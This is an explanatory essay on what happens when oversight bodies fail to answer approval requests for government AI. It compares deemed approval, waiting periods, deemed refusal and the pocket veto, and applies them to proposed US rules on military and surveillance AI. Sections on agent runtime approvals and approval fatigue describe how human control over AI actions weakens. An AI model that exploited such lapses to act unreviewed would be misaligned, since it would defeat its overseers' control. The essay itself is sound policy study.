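# Default rules for unanswered approval requests in government AI

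## What it means for an approval request to go unanswered

Governments often require officials to get permission before they do something risky or intrusive. For example, a police officer asks a judge for a warrant, and a ministry asks a legislature for money. A law can likewise require an agency to get approval before it uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or before the system takes a particular step. Some requests will go unanswered, and a default rule determines what happens then. Under a default-allow rule, the agency may go ahead if no answer arrives in time. Under a default-deny rule, it must wait for approval.

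Unanswered requests are likely to arise in sensitive areas. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that governments will deploy the most advanced AI in military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement work, where outside checks are already weak. If an overseer in one of these areas rarely manages to answer, the default determines the outcome of most requests.

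### The parts of an approval rule

An approval rule has five parts. The requester is the official or agency that asks for approval. The overseer is the person or body whose approval the requester needs, such as a court, a legislature, a board or a senior official. The request describes what the requester wants to do. The review clock is the time the overseer has to answer, and the rules for starting, pausing and restarting it. The default is what happens if the clock runs out before the overseer answers.

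A fictional agency that investigates fraud wants an AI system to link people's tax, travel and purchase records and propose investigations. The law requires the agency to ask a five-member board first. The board has 14 days to decide, and it needs three votes either to approve or to deny the request. The agency files its request, the board's office confirms receipt, and day 14 passes without a decision. On day 15, the agency may switch the system on under a default-allow rule, but under a default-deny rule it still lacks permission.

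Even "14 days" can be ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), a guide for legislators by the US Congress's research staff, explains that a law can count calendar days or only days when Congress is in session, can exclude weekends and holidays, and may need to specify whether the day of filing counts. If the fictional board counts calendar days, most of the 14 days for a request that arrives just before Christmas could pass while the members are away.

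The agency is asking the board for a deployment approval, which is permission to put an AI system into use for a stated purpose. Overseers usually take weeks or months to decide on these. Once the system is running, it may also need action approvals, each of which covers a single step, such as pulling one person's purchase records or opening a file on them. Someone often has to give these within seconds or minutes.

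Action approvals are already routine in software. AI agents, programs that carry out a task step by step using tools such as a web browser or a command line, can stop and ask their user before they act. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues the safeguards on such agents. It calls this one "runtime approval" and finds that it is the only category of safeguard that pauses the agent so that a human can decide. Several coding agents in the catalogue ask for approval of each command separately.

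People seem to treat large and small requests differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, but only 3% of its requests to take single steps. A coding plan is very different from a government deployment, and part of the gap must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with and most single commands are harmless. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a rule suited to deployment approvals will also suit action approvals.

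The defaults also affect deployments and individual agent actions differently. An agency can usually wait 14 days before it deploys something, but an agent that has to wait 14 days to run one database query is useless. If the agent instead goes ahead after 30 seconds of silence, the overseer has hardly any time to read the request.

### Four reasons for the silence

The board may have decided nothing by day 14 because it agrees with the request. Its members may have read it, found nothing wrong with it, and seen no need to meet to say so. This is most likely under default-allow, where the agency can go ahead without any action from the board.

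Or the board has too much to read. The request is in a pile with sixty others and nobody has opened it.

The board may also deadlock, meaning that neither side gets the three votes it needs. If all five members vote yes or no, one side must win, so a deadlock can happen only if a member is absent, abstains or holds a third opinion. For example, two members might be in favour and two against, while the fifth would approve only if the agency left out the purchase records.

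Finally, the board may lack members. If only two seats are filled, the board cannot produce three votes, even if both members agree. A body's quorum is the number of members who must take part for its decisions to be valid, and real boards do fall below it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US federal body that reviews government surveillance, needs at least three members to conduct business, as former member Travis LeBlanc explained to Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers*. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the board had no quorum that September. By the following April it had one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), though it was still publishing staff reports under rules that the full board had adopted for such a period. So a body can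 keep producing documents, and presumably answering its mail, after it has lost the power to make decisions as a board.

The reason a request goes unanswered matters because the same default has a different effect in each case. If the board agrees with the request, default-allow gives the agency the approval it would have received anyway, and default-deny only wastes time. If nobody has opened the request, default-allow lets the system run without the review the law was meant to secure. In a deadlock, the members have judged the request and fewer than three support it, so two votes are enough for approval under default-allow and for refusal under default-deny.

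The remedies also differ. More time or staff will help an overloaded board but will do little for a deadlocked one, which needs a way to break ties or a compromise that a third member can accept. A board without enough members needs appointments, and the person who makes them may be the requester's own superior. President Trump heads the executive branch, which PCLOB oversees, and he fired two of the board's members without cause. Litigation over the firings was still going in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to protect the board. In July 2026, Trump also left a federal election commission without leadership. Career staff could continue its daily work, but *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the vacancies could affect decisions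 on voting technology and standards.

An agency will find it hard to tell the four cases apart. It can count the empty seats, since a board's membership is normally public, but agreement, overload and deadlock all look the same from outside because the agency receives no reply in any of them. The board may also deliberate in private, particularly on surveillance. The reasons can overlap, as when three remaining members have a backlog and disagree about the one request they did read. A member who wants to avoid blame for either answer has no reason to explain why the board hasn't replied.

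An American deportation case from the 1970s shows that even a court with the whole record may be unable to explain why a request went unanswered. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law then required the executive branch to report each suspension to Congress. Either house could cancel it by passing a resolution before the end of the following session. If neither did, Chadha could stay, which made this a default-allow rule with a very long deadline. Congress did nothing for almost a year and a half. On 12 December 1975, a week before the deadline, a subcommittee chairman introduced a resolution against Chadha and five others, telling the House that the committee had reviewed 340 cases. The House passed it four days later without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed text. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the ruling that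 ended the dispute, the Supreme Court could attribute the delay only to "reasons not disclosed by the record".

In early December 1975, Chadha's lawyers could reasonably have taken the silence for consent. In most of the other cases, the silence may have meant that at least the committee consented. It is much less clear that the rest of the House had any view of those cases.

Judges have nonetheless drawn conclusions from congressional silence. In *The Sounds of Silence* (2013), Alan Morrison, who had argued Chadha's side before the Supreme Court, describes how justices in major cases on presidential power treated inaction by Congress sometimes as an implied grant of authority and sometimes as an implied denial. He argues that it should count as neither. That seems right for the fictional board too, unless the law states in advance what the board's silence will mean.

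An explicit yes can also be hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests from AI agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Requiring the overseer to answer would therefore not guarantee that anyone has thought about the request.

### Why AI makes the question pressing

Unanswered requests are an old problem, and AI makes it worse, partly by increasing the number of requests. Suppose the fictional board can study two requests a week and the agencies under it send ten. Once the wait exceeds the 14-day deadline, eight requests a week expire unread, and the default decides 80% of cases. If the agencies start drafting requests with AI and send fifty a week, the share rises to 96%. Under a default-deny rule that keeps every request open until the board answers, ten requests a week would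 leave a queue of more than 400 after a year.

The numbers are far larger for action approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, it becomes "impossible for humans to approve each action". It proposes reserving human decisions for certain points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is.

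Overseers who try to answer every request get worse at it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one of the permission requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most such requests with an automated check, and the testers had little at stake in a test environment, so the rates may be lower than they would be for officials with real responsibilities. These caveats do less to explain the decline over a session.

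The other difference is speed. A board that objects late can still do some good if the agency has only begun to hire staff and print forms. But an AI system might link the records of a million people on the first night. If the board votes no on day 20, the agency can switch the system off and perhaps delete the links, but it cannot undo an investigation that the suspect's employer has already heard about. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an approval request made after an agent has done something irreversible as "notification rather than control", and the same applies to any objection that arrives after the harm is done.

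Forethought also expects the speed of AI to make ordinary human oversight harder, and worries that AI will replace officials who might have refused or delayed an unlawful order. But it notes that AI systems automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. That would help an overseer find out afterwards what went wrong, but it would not give the fictional board more time before day 14.

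### How the US Congress says yes or no

When the overseer is the US Congress, answering is itself slow. To make law, both houses must pass a bill or a joint resolution, which are equivalent for this purpose, and send it to the president. If the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each house vote for it again, which takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators when every seat is filled and every member votes.

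The Constitution sets a default for when a president does not answer. Under the text in FindLaw's *Article I, Section 7*, a bill that the president neither signs nor returns within ten days, excluding Sundays, becomes law as if signed. If Congress prevents the bill's return by adjourning, it does not become law, so the president's silence can count as either approval or refusal.

For about fifty years, Congress used the legislative veto to supervise the executive. It would give an agency a power by statute but keep the right to block particular uses of it through a simple resolution of one house or a concurrent resolution of both, neither of which went to the president. Congress enacted the first legislative veto in 1932, and by 1975 there were 295 such procedures in 196 statutes. One of them was the power to deport Chadha after all.

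In *INS v. Chadha* the Supreme Court struck down that provision. Chief Justice Burger, writing for six of the nine justices, reasoned that the House's vote was lawmaking because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, and that lawmaking requires passage by both houses and presentment to the president. Justice White, in dissent, suggested treating the suspension of deportation as a proposal to Congress and the absence of a veto as both houses' approval. The majority replied that letting Congress enact the executive's proposals "by mere silence" was incompatible with the Constitution. Two weeks later the Court also upheld a lower court's decision against a two-house veto.

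Courts have generally struck down only the legislative veto and left the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court did in Chadha's case, so the executive kept the powers that the vetoes had checked. Justice Rehnquist objected in a separate dissent that Congress would never have wanted the executive to be able to suspend deportations without that check.

Since 1983, Congress has not been able to block an executive action by a vote of one or both houses alone. It can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, but a president who supports the action will probably veto it, so objectors would usually need two-thirds of each house. Congress can instead write the law to require a joint resolution of approval, which lets a simple majority in either house stop the action by withholding consent. The Congressional Research Service advises legislators choosing between the two to consider what the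 baseline is "if Congress fails to act".

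## The different legal effects silence can have

If the fraud board has not answered by day 14, the agency may switch its system on under default-allow but not under default-deny. That rule alone does not determine what happens if the board votes no on day 20 or a taxpayer sues on day 100. Legislatures have written several versions of each default, which differ in whether the requester may act once the time is up, whether the overseer can still object afterwards, and whether anyone can challenge the result.

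### When silence lets the requester go ahead

Deemed approval, the most generous rule for a requester, is a legal rule that treats silence past a deadline as a grant of the request. New Hampshire applies it to state agencies in general. The New Hampshire General Court's *Agency Action on Applications, Petitions and Requests* (1994) gives an agency 30 days to point out errors in an application and ask for more information. The agency must approve the application, deny it or start a formal proceeding within 60 days of receiving it or, if the agency made a timely request for more information, within 60 days of receiving the applicant's reply. It gets extra time only if the applicant agrees in writing. If it misses the deadline, the General Court's *Failure of Agency to Act* (2018) treats the permit as granted, and the applicant can demand written confirmation within 14 days.

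The applicant may then act with the same permit that an explicit approval would have given, but must still obey every other law that covers the activity. Neither provision lets the agency refuse on day 70 after a late review, or lets a neighbour challenge a permit that no official decided to grant. Other laws would have to supply those powers. The EU's AI Act also allows tacit approval for some real-world tests of AI systems.

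A legislature can also grant the request by default and let the overseer revoke the approval later. Minnesota allows this in part. Its agencies have 60 days to act on a licence application, after which the licence counts as granted, but the Minnesota Legislature's *Time Limitation* preserves an agency's right to suspend, limit, revoke or change the licence if the holder fails to comply with the applicable laws or rules. An agency that reads the file late can therefore act on a breach of the rules, but this wording gives it no right to revoke a licence merely because it thinks it would have used its discretion to refuse. A law meant to let the overseer fully reconsider the request would have to allow revocation for any reason that could have justified a refusal.

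Minnesota protects its agencies more through the review clock. The 60 days do not start until the application is complete. An agency can extend the deadline by explaining in writing that it needs more time to prevent serious harm to public health, safety or welfare, and no court may review that decision. Agencies can also use provisions like these to manipulate the deadline. A board that meets periodically can take 60 days from its first meeting after the application arrives, so the clock may never start for a board that cannot meet. The rule does not apply to applications that require a public hearing or an environmental impact statement.

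A waiting period gives the requester less than either kind of deemed approval. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2017), either agency can demand more documents, which extends the wait until up to 30 days after the companies supply them. Only a court can extend it further. The companies may merge when the wait ends, but the agencies' failure to act does not bar a proceeding against the merger "at any time" under other laws. PolicyRisk's *Premerger Notification and Waiting Period*, a copy of the statute updated in April 2026, has the same wording.

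So the companies can close the deal without any assurance that it is legal. The agencies can still object, but they now have to persuade a court, and they may be asking it to break up a company that has already combined its staff and factories. Because the clause covers "any proceeding", it also preserves other people's claims.

Under the weakest rule, the requester must notify the overseer, but the overseer's answer has no legal effect. A provision from December 2023, printed in the notes to the PolicyRisk copy, is close to this rule. If a merger will require a review by the Defense Department, the companies must send that department the same information they send the antitrust agencies, during the same waiting period. The provision doesn't add a separate waiting period or give the department power to stop the deal. Unless another law gives it that power, the department has to persuade the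 FTC or the Justice Department to use theirs.

### When silence stops the requester

Legislatures often adopt deemed refusal to help applicants, even though it sounds hostile to them. An applicant usually needs a decision before they can appeal, so without deemed refusal an authority could keep an application out of the courts indefinitely by never deciding it.

The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) uses deemed refusal for building and land-use applications. According to a guide from the NSW Land and Environment Court dated May 2023, the authority, often a local council, has 40 days to decide on ordinary development, 60 for projects such as mines or those that need a further approval from another body, and 90 for projects of state significance. After that, the state's *Environmental Planning and Assessment Act 1979* treats the application as refused, but only for the purpose of an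 appeal. The applicant still may not build. The authority can still approve or refuse the application, and a late decision does not by itself end an appeal already under way.

The court that hears the appeal has all the powers the council had, and its ruling counts as the council's final decision, so the applicant gets a decision on the merits from a judge. The court can rule even if another body has not given an agreement the law requires. But applicants have to work out which waiting period applies before they appeal. Mondaq's *Integrated development* describes an applicant who appealed on day 41. The court held that the project also needed a water approval, so the 60-day period applied and the appeal was premature.

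American freedom-of-information law also lets a requester go to court when an agency doesn't answer, but the court plays a smaller part. A federal agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release the requested records, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A requester who dislikes the decision must normally appeal within the agency before suing. If the agency misses the deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first.

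The Federal Election Commission tried to get round this in a case that an appeals court decided in 2013. It had told a watchdog group within the 20 days that it would produce records later, and argued that this counted as a decision. The court disagreed in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (FindLaw). It held that an agency has to state which records it will release, which it will withhold and why, and cannot "simply decide to later decide". Otherwise the group would have had no decision to appeal within the agency, and could not have sued without appealing first. Still, a missed deadline does not mean that the records are released. In exceptional circumstances, an agency that is working diligently can keep working on the request under the court's supervision.

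NSW has been moving some of its planning decisions towards default-allow. The NSW Parliament's *Environmental Planning and Assessment Amendment (Planning System Reforms) Bill 2025* proposed, as introduced, deemed approval for small departures from the standards that fast-tracked projects must meet. Councils would have 10 days to answer, according to the NSW Department of Planning's *Planning system reform to help build NSW's future*. The bill kept deemed refusal after 40 days for certain changes to an existing consent. For minor changes, an authority that had not decided within 14 days would lose the power to refuse, but the applicant would still not have permission. The Environmental Defenders Office's *NSW planning law reforms pass into law* (2025) reports that the package passed. The NSW Parliament's *Environmental Planning and Assessment Amendment (60 Day Deemed Approval) Bill 2025*,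 a separate proposal by upper house member John Ruddick, would have turned silence into approval after 60 days for a wide range of applications.

Under the harshest rules, silence ends the request, and the requester can only start again. In a mild example from the NSW Act, an applicant cannot appeal under the Act's main appeals division when an authority fails to decide on a complying development certificate, the fast-track permit for routine projects, though other legal routes may exist. The pocket veto in the US Constitution is a much clearer example.

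### The pocket veto

The president, as overseer, can approve or reject a bill by staying silent. After ten days of silence the bill becomes law, unless Congress has prevented its return by adjourning. This is the strongest kind of deemed approval, since the president cannot object later and opponents must get the law repealed or persuade a court that it is unconstitutional. If Congress has prevented the bill's return, silence rejects it, which is known as a pocket veto. Congress can override an ordinary veto, but a pocket veto is "absolute" because the bill never goes back to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Pocket Veto* explains. James Madison first used the pocket veto in 1812.

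The effect of the president's silence therefore depends on what counts as an adjournment that prevents return. Six Native American tribes or bands in Washington State brought the question to the Supreme Court. Their claims against the government depended on a bill that Congress had passed. Congress ended its session less than ten days after sending the bill to President Coolidge, who neither signed nor returned it. The tribes argued that only a Congress's final adjournment should count, because a Congress is a single body for its whole two-year term. They also argued that the president could have returned the bill by leaving it with an officer of the house it came from.

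In *The Pocket Veto Case* (1929), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tribes. It held that the ten days were calendar days and that the president could return a bill only to a house that was sitting. The Court reasoned that the president would presumably have returned the bill given the full ten days, so its failure was "attributable solely to the action of Congress in adjourning". The government's lawyers had warned that a win for the tribes would revive 120 bills, some of them very old. That number is consistent with the Heritage Foundation's *Pocket Veto*, which counts 479 pocket vetoes up to 1929, about a quarter of them between sessions.

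Nine years later, in *Wright v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the effect of that decision. Congress had sent President Roosevelt a bill to reopen David Wright's claim. The Senate took a three-day recess while the House kept sitting, and during the recess Roosevelt had his objections delivered to the Secretary of the Senate, one day before his time ran out. Wright argued that this did not count as returning the bill, so the ten days had passed without a valid return and the bill had become law. The Court disagreed, holding that "the Congress" had not adjourned when only one house was in recess, and that a working officer of the Senate could accept the bill. In an opinion on the same kind of recess, the U.S. Department of Justice also doubted that Congress had adjourned.

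The Court in *Wright* wanted to protect the president's chance to consider a bill and Congress's chance to consider the president's objections. It explained its earlier insistence that a bill be returned to a house in session as a worry about long breaks, during which an officer might hold a bill for months with no public record of when it arrived. That worry has much less force when the Senate will be back within days, as it was in *Wright*.

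*Kennedy v. Sampson* (1974) concerned a short break by both houses. In December 1970, Congress sent President Nixon a bill to support the training of family doctors and then left for Christmas, with the Secretary of the Senate authorised to receive messages. Nixon announced that he disapproved of the bill but did not return it. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had voted for it, sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington held that it had become law because a brief mid-session break did not prevent a return when an agent was there to accept one. Nixon was legally silent despite his public announcement because he had not answered in the form the Constitution required.

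The dispute over what counts as an adjournment is about who controls the default. If every break by Congress counts, a president who receives a bill shortly before a holiday can kill it by doing nothing, even if two-thirds of each house would have voted to override a veto. Congress could protect the bill only by sending it earlier or staying in session. If an agent at the Capitol can receive returned bills during a break, Congress can leave when it likes, and a president who objects to a bill has to return it and risk an override.

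Lawyers for each branch have preferred the reading that favours it. A representative of the House Judiciary Committee argued in 1929 that officers of Congress could accept returned bills. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pocket Veto Clause*, written for the executive, argues that the clause covers every adjournment in the constitutional sense, even if Congress has arranged to make a return possible. It argues that the drafters wanted to avoid long uncertainty about the fate of bills. That is a fair reason to want a clear rule, but a rule letting agents accept bills in every break would be just as clear.

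India's Supreme Court has also ruled on executive silence. A state bill needs the assent of the state's governor, whom the president of India appoints, and the constitution sets no fixed deadline for giving it. In *State of Tamil Nadu v. Governor of Tamil Nadu*, decided on 8 April 2025, two judges found that the governor had unlawfully held up ten bills, some of them for years. They used the court's power to do "complete justice" to treat the bills as having received assent, and they set deadlines for future cases.

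The president then asked the court for advice on the general questions. On 20 November 2025, five judges advised that courts could neither impose such deadlines nor supply a deemed assent, because judges would then be taking over a job that the constitution gives to someone else. If a governor's delay is long, unexplained and indefinite, a court can only order the governor to decide, without directing what the decision should be. Until the governor decides, the silence counts as neither assent nor refusal, and the bill stays pending.

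### What each rule would mean for the fraud board

In the table below, the fictional board says nothing for 14 days, and on day 20 three members vote against the system.

| Rule for silence | May the agency switch the system on? | What can the board do on day 20? | Who can challenge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval, as in New Hampshire | Yes, from day 15, with full permission | Nothing, unless another law lets it intervene | Taxpayers, if another law lets them sue |
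| Deemed approval with a broad power to revoke | Yes, from day 15 | Withdraw the permission | The agency could contest the withdrawal, if the law allows |
| Waiting period, as for US mergers | Yes, from day 15, but without approval | Sue, if it has the power and legal grounds | Anyone who already had grounds to sue |
| Notice with no power to block | Yes, once it has given notice | Complain to the legislature or the public | Anyone with grounds to sue over the system itself |
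| Deemed refusal with an appeal | No | Refuse formally, though an appeal can continue | The agency, from day 15 |
| Refusal with no remedy | No | Nothing, because the request is dead | Nobody, and the agency must ask again |

Copying one of these rules into a law on government AI could have unexpected results. The merger waiting period works because a separate law forbids mergers that harm competition, so the agencies can still sue after the period ends. If no law restricts how the fraud agency links people's records, the board would have little more power after a waiting period expired than it would under a notice rule. Minnesota's version of revocation has a similar limit, since the board could act only if the agency broke a rule.

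Most of these deadlines also exist to protect private people from a slow government. A homeowner who has waited months for a council has a good claim to some relief. But the fraud agency is itself part of the government. The taxpayers whose records it wants have the most at stake, and they may never learn of the request. If one of them did challenge a deemed approval in court, the judge would have no reasons from the board to review, which is also a problem with tied votes.

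Under deemed refusal, the outcome of the agency's appeal would depend on the court's powers. A court with powers like those of the NSW court would decide for itself whether the fraud system should run. A court following the freedom-of-information model might give the board more time and supervise its progress, while one following India's advisory opinion could order the board to decide. An order might be enough for a board with a backlog of unread requests. But a deadlocked board could obey the order by voting again and still be deadlocked, and a board with two members cannot produce three votes. In those two cases, only the NSW approach would get the agency an answer, but a judge would be making a decision that the legislature had given to the board.

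## Where rules and proposals for government AI put the default

Few rules on government AI state what happens if the overseer never answers, so readers usually have to infer the default from the wording. If senior officials must approve a weapon before the military fields it, the military can't field it without their answer. If the military only has to notify a committee 15 days ahead, it can field the weapon even if the committee never replies.

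Most of the strictest American rules are only bills or proposals. The default-deny rule in force for American autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, and the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

### Approval by Congress

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes the most far-reaching default-deny rule. A statute would ban AI from "Protected Use Cases" unless Congress had passed another statute allowing it. These are areas of government where AI could threaten the constitutional order and where remedies after the fact are weak. Congress would list them, and O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. The ban would not affect the many federal agencies that do no work of this kind.

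Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress would approve narrow AI in advance, which he thinks is unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale. It would also approve testing and development in advance, because an agency can't precisely describe a system to Congress if it isn't allowed to build it. O'Keefe would also fund prototypes generously, partly to attract vendors who might otherwise worry that Congress would reject the finished product.

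Once a system was ready, the executive would send Congress a report with a technical description, the planned safeguards and the test results. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill permitting that deployment. The bill could set an expiry date, list the changes the agency may make to the software, or void the approval if the agency drops a safeguard. The ban would still cover every other system. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A new research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, would help members assess the requests.

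One of O'Keefe's examples, a system that combines records several agencies hold lawfully, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution, very closely resembles the fictional fraud system. Under his scheme, the fraud agency could build and test its system but could not switch it on at day 15 or day 500 unless Congress had passed a law. The review has no deadline, so the system would stay off if a committee never scheduled the bill, just as it would if the bill were voted down.

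O'Keefe compares the scheme to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, but it is harder to satisfy because both houses, not just the Senate, would have to pass the deployment bill. He accepts that gridlock is a reasonable worry.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a similar rule for weapons in S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which she introduced in June. The bill would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It makes some exceptions, such as systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary of defense could send a request to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The request would have to explain why a weapon with a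 human choosing the targets could not do the job. The Pentagon could field the weapon only if Congress then enacted a joint resolution of approval.

Gillibrand's bill, unlike O'Keefe's proposal, includes a timetable. A resolution qualifies for the fast track only if a member introduces it within 30 days of the request. If the committee has not reported it 20 calendar days later, it goes to the full chamber. Senators could not debate the motion to take it up, and they would have at most ten hours to debate the resolution itself. By default, then, the resolution gets out of committee, but the weapon stays banned unless Congress acts. The bill does not require any member to introduce the resolution or call it up for a vote.

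Under this fast procedure, senators could not amend the resolution, and its prescribed wording approves the system "described in the request". The secretary would therefore write the terms, and Congress could only accept or reject them. O'Keefe wants Congress to negotiate safeguards instead. An approval would last three years, after which the secretary would have to ask again.

### Approval inside the Pentagon

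No statute currently requires Congress to approve each autonomous weapon. The main check is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires senior officials to approve a weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The approval requirement has no deadline, so any one of these officials can hold up a weapon by not answering. If later changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets take it outside the original approval, the military must obtain both sets of approvals again.

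The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. It also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected, and some supervised defensive systems. The department is supposed to document its reasons for treating a weapon as exempt. Still, the default offers no protection if the people developing a weapon conclude, rightly or wrongly, that they don't need to request approval.

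*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a guide to the annual defence policy law (the National Defense Authorization Act), explains that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need". Any of the reviewing officials can ask for a waiver, so in principle one could do so when another is slow to act on a request.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and President Trump told it to do so in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He signed the memorandum on 5 June and gave the Pentagon 90 days, so the deadline is in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

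No new version of the directive seems to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December report on the military's plans for a new drone command, does not mention one. Congress may hear before the public does because, as Basumallik and colleagues note, an earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. For now, the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rule, and the reported terms of the president's order do not settle whether the rewrite will keep the two rounds of approval.

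Congress could settle this by putting the review into a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 would do that, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon. It would require another update of the directive within a year, with procedures for identifying the humans responsible for authorising and stopping the use of force. However, the Senate draft doesn't directly address the waiver process. If the deputy secretary could still waive the three required approvals, the statute would not be much stricter than the present directive.

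Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add robust limits to the act.

Gillibrand's bill would require a separate written approval for a wider range of "high-consequence" military AI, including autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting, some cyber operations, or the analysis of people in the United States. A senior official would have to confirm that the department had completed the necessary steps, such as testing the system realistically, reviewing its legality, and giving operators a way to shut it down. The bill sets no deadline for the official, so silence would block operational use, although testing in a controlled environment could go ahead.

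The written approval would need only one official to agree, fewer than the directive requires. The secretary would choose that official from those at or above the rank of under secretary or vice chairman, and could presumably designate someone else if the official never answered. But the approval would also cover cyber operations, which the directive leaves out. The bill's bans would still apply, so an under secretary's signature could not authorise an autonomous weapon that needed a resolution from Congress.

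### Bans that the executive can lift by itself

Other rules ban an agency from using AI in a certain way but let one of the agency's own officials lift the ban. These are default-deny rules in form, but the agency doesn't have to ask an outside overseer, so an overseer's silence cannot block the use.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon or to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It would also ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The secretary of defense could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for one system at a time, for up to a year, and could renew the waiver.

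To issue a waiver, the secretary would have to sign it personally and certify both that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result its commander did not intend. But Congress would learn of the waiver up to five days after the secretary issued it, and could reverse it only by passing a law.

The nuclear and surveillance bans have no waiver, so only a new statute could lift them. If Congress did not act, the Pentagon could not proceed on those subjects, just as under O'Keefe's scheme. The bill's strictness therefore varies by subject.

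Responsible Statecraft reported that Slotkin expected the text of her bill to go into the 2027 defence act. The Senate committee's draft contains a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But Liang traces most of the draft's language on autonomous weapons and military AI to a different bill, from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and describes its protections against domestic surveillance as less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

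Congress has banned the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and from certain other foreign sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, or for military activities such as counterterrorism.

The main rule for most of the civilian government is memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices, including testing a system before deployment and assessing its impact, and must stop using any system they can't bring into compliance.

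The agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but must find in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. If the officer never answers a waiver request, the practice still applies, so this too is default-deny. But the fraud agency in the running example would be asking one of its own officials, who works for the same agency head as the people who want the system. The memo is also only policy, so a later administration could replace it without asking Congress. It does not cover national security systems.

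### Notice to Congress

Gillibrand's bill also contains a weaker rule. The secretary would have to notify the two Armed Services Committees at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of high-consequence AI, and the Pentagon could go ahead on day 15. The notice would describe the system, its mission, its test results and its safeguards, and identify the people accountable for it.

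This is formally a waiting period, but it gives the committees less power than the merger rule gives the antitrust agencies. The committees could hold a hearing, complain to the secretary or try to persuade Congress to pass a law, though Congress could not realistically pass one over a likely veto in 15 days.

Only the first deployment of each *category* triggers the notice. If the Pentagon treated all AI that recommends targets as one category, the committees might receive notice of a system for finding missile launchers but not of a very different system later used to find people. The secretary could also notify the committees up to 48 hours after a deployment by declaring and explaining extraordinary circumstances. Even then, the senior official would have to approve the system in writing before anyone used it.

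The bill has a separate rule for autonomous weapons exempt from its ban. The secretary would have to send the defence committees a written certification 30 days before fielding one, stating which exemption applies and which limits on time, place and mission the Pentagon has approved. The committees would again have no vote, and unlike the 15-day rule, this one has no exception for emergencies.

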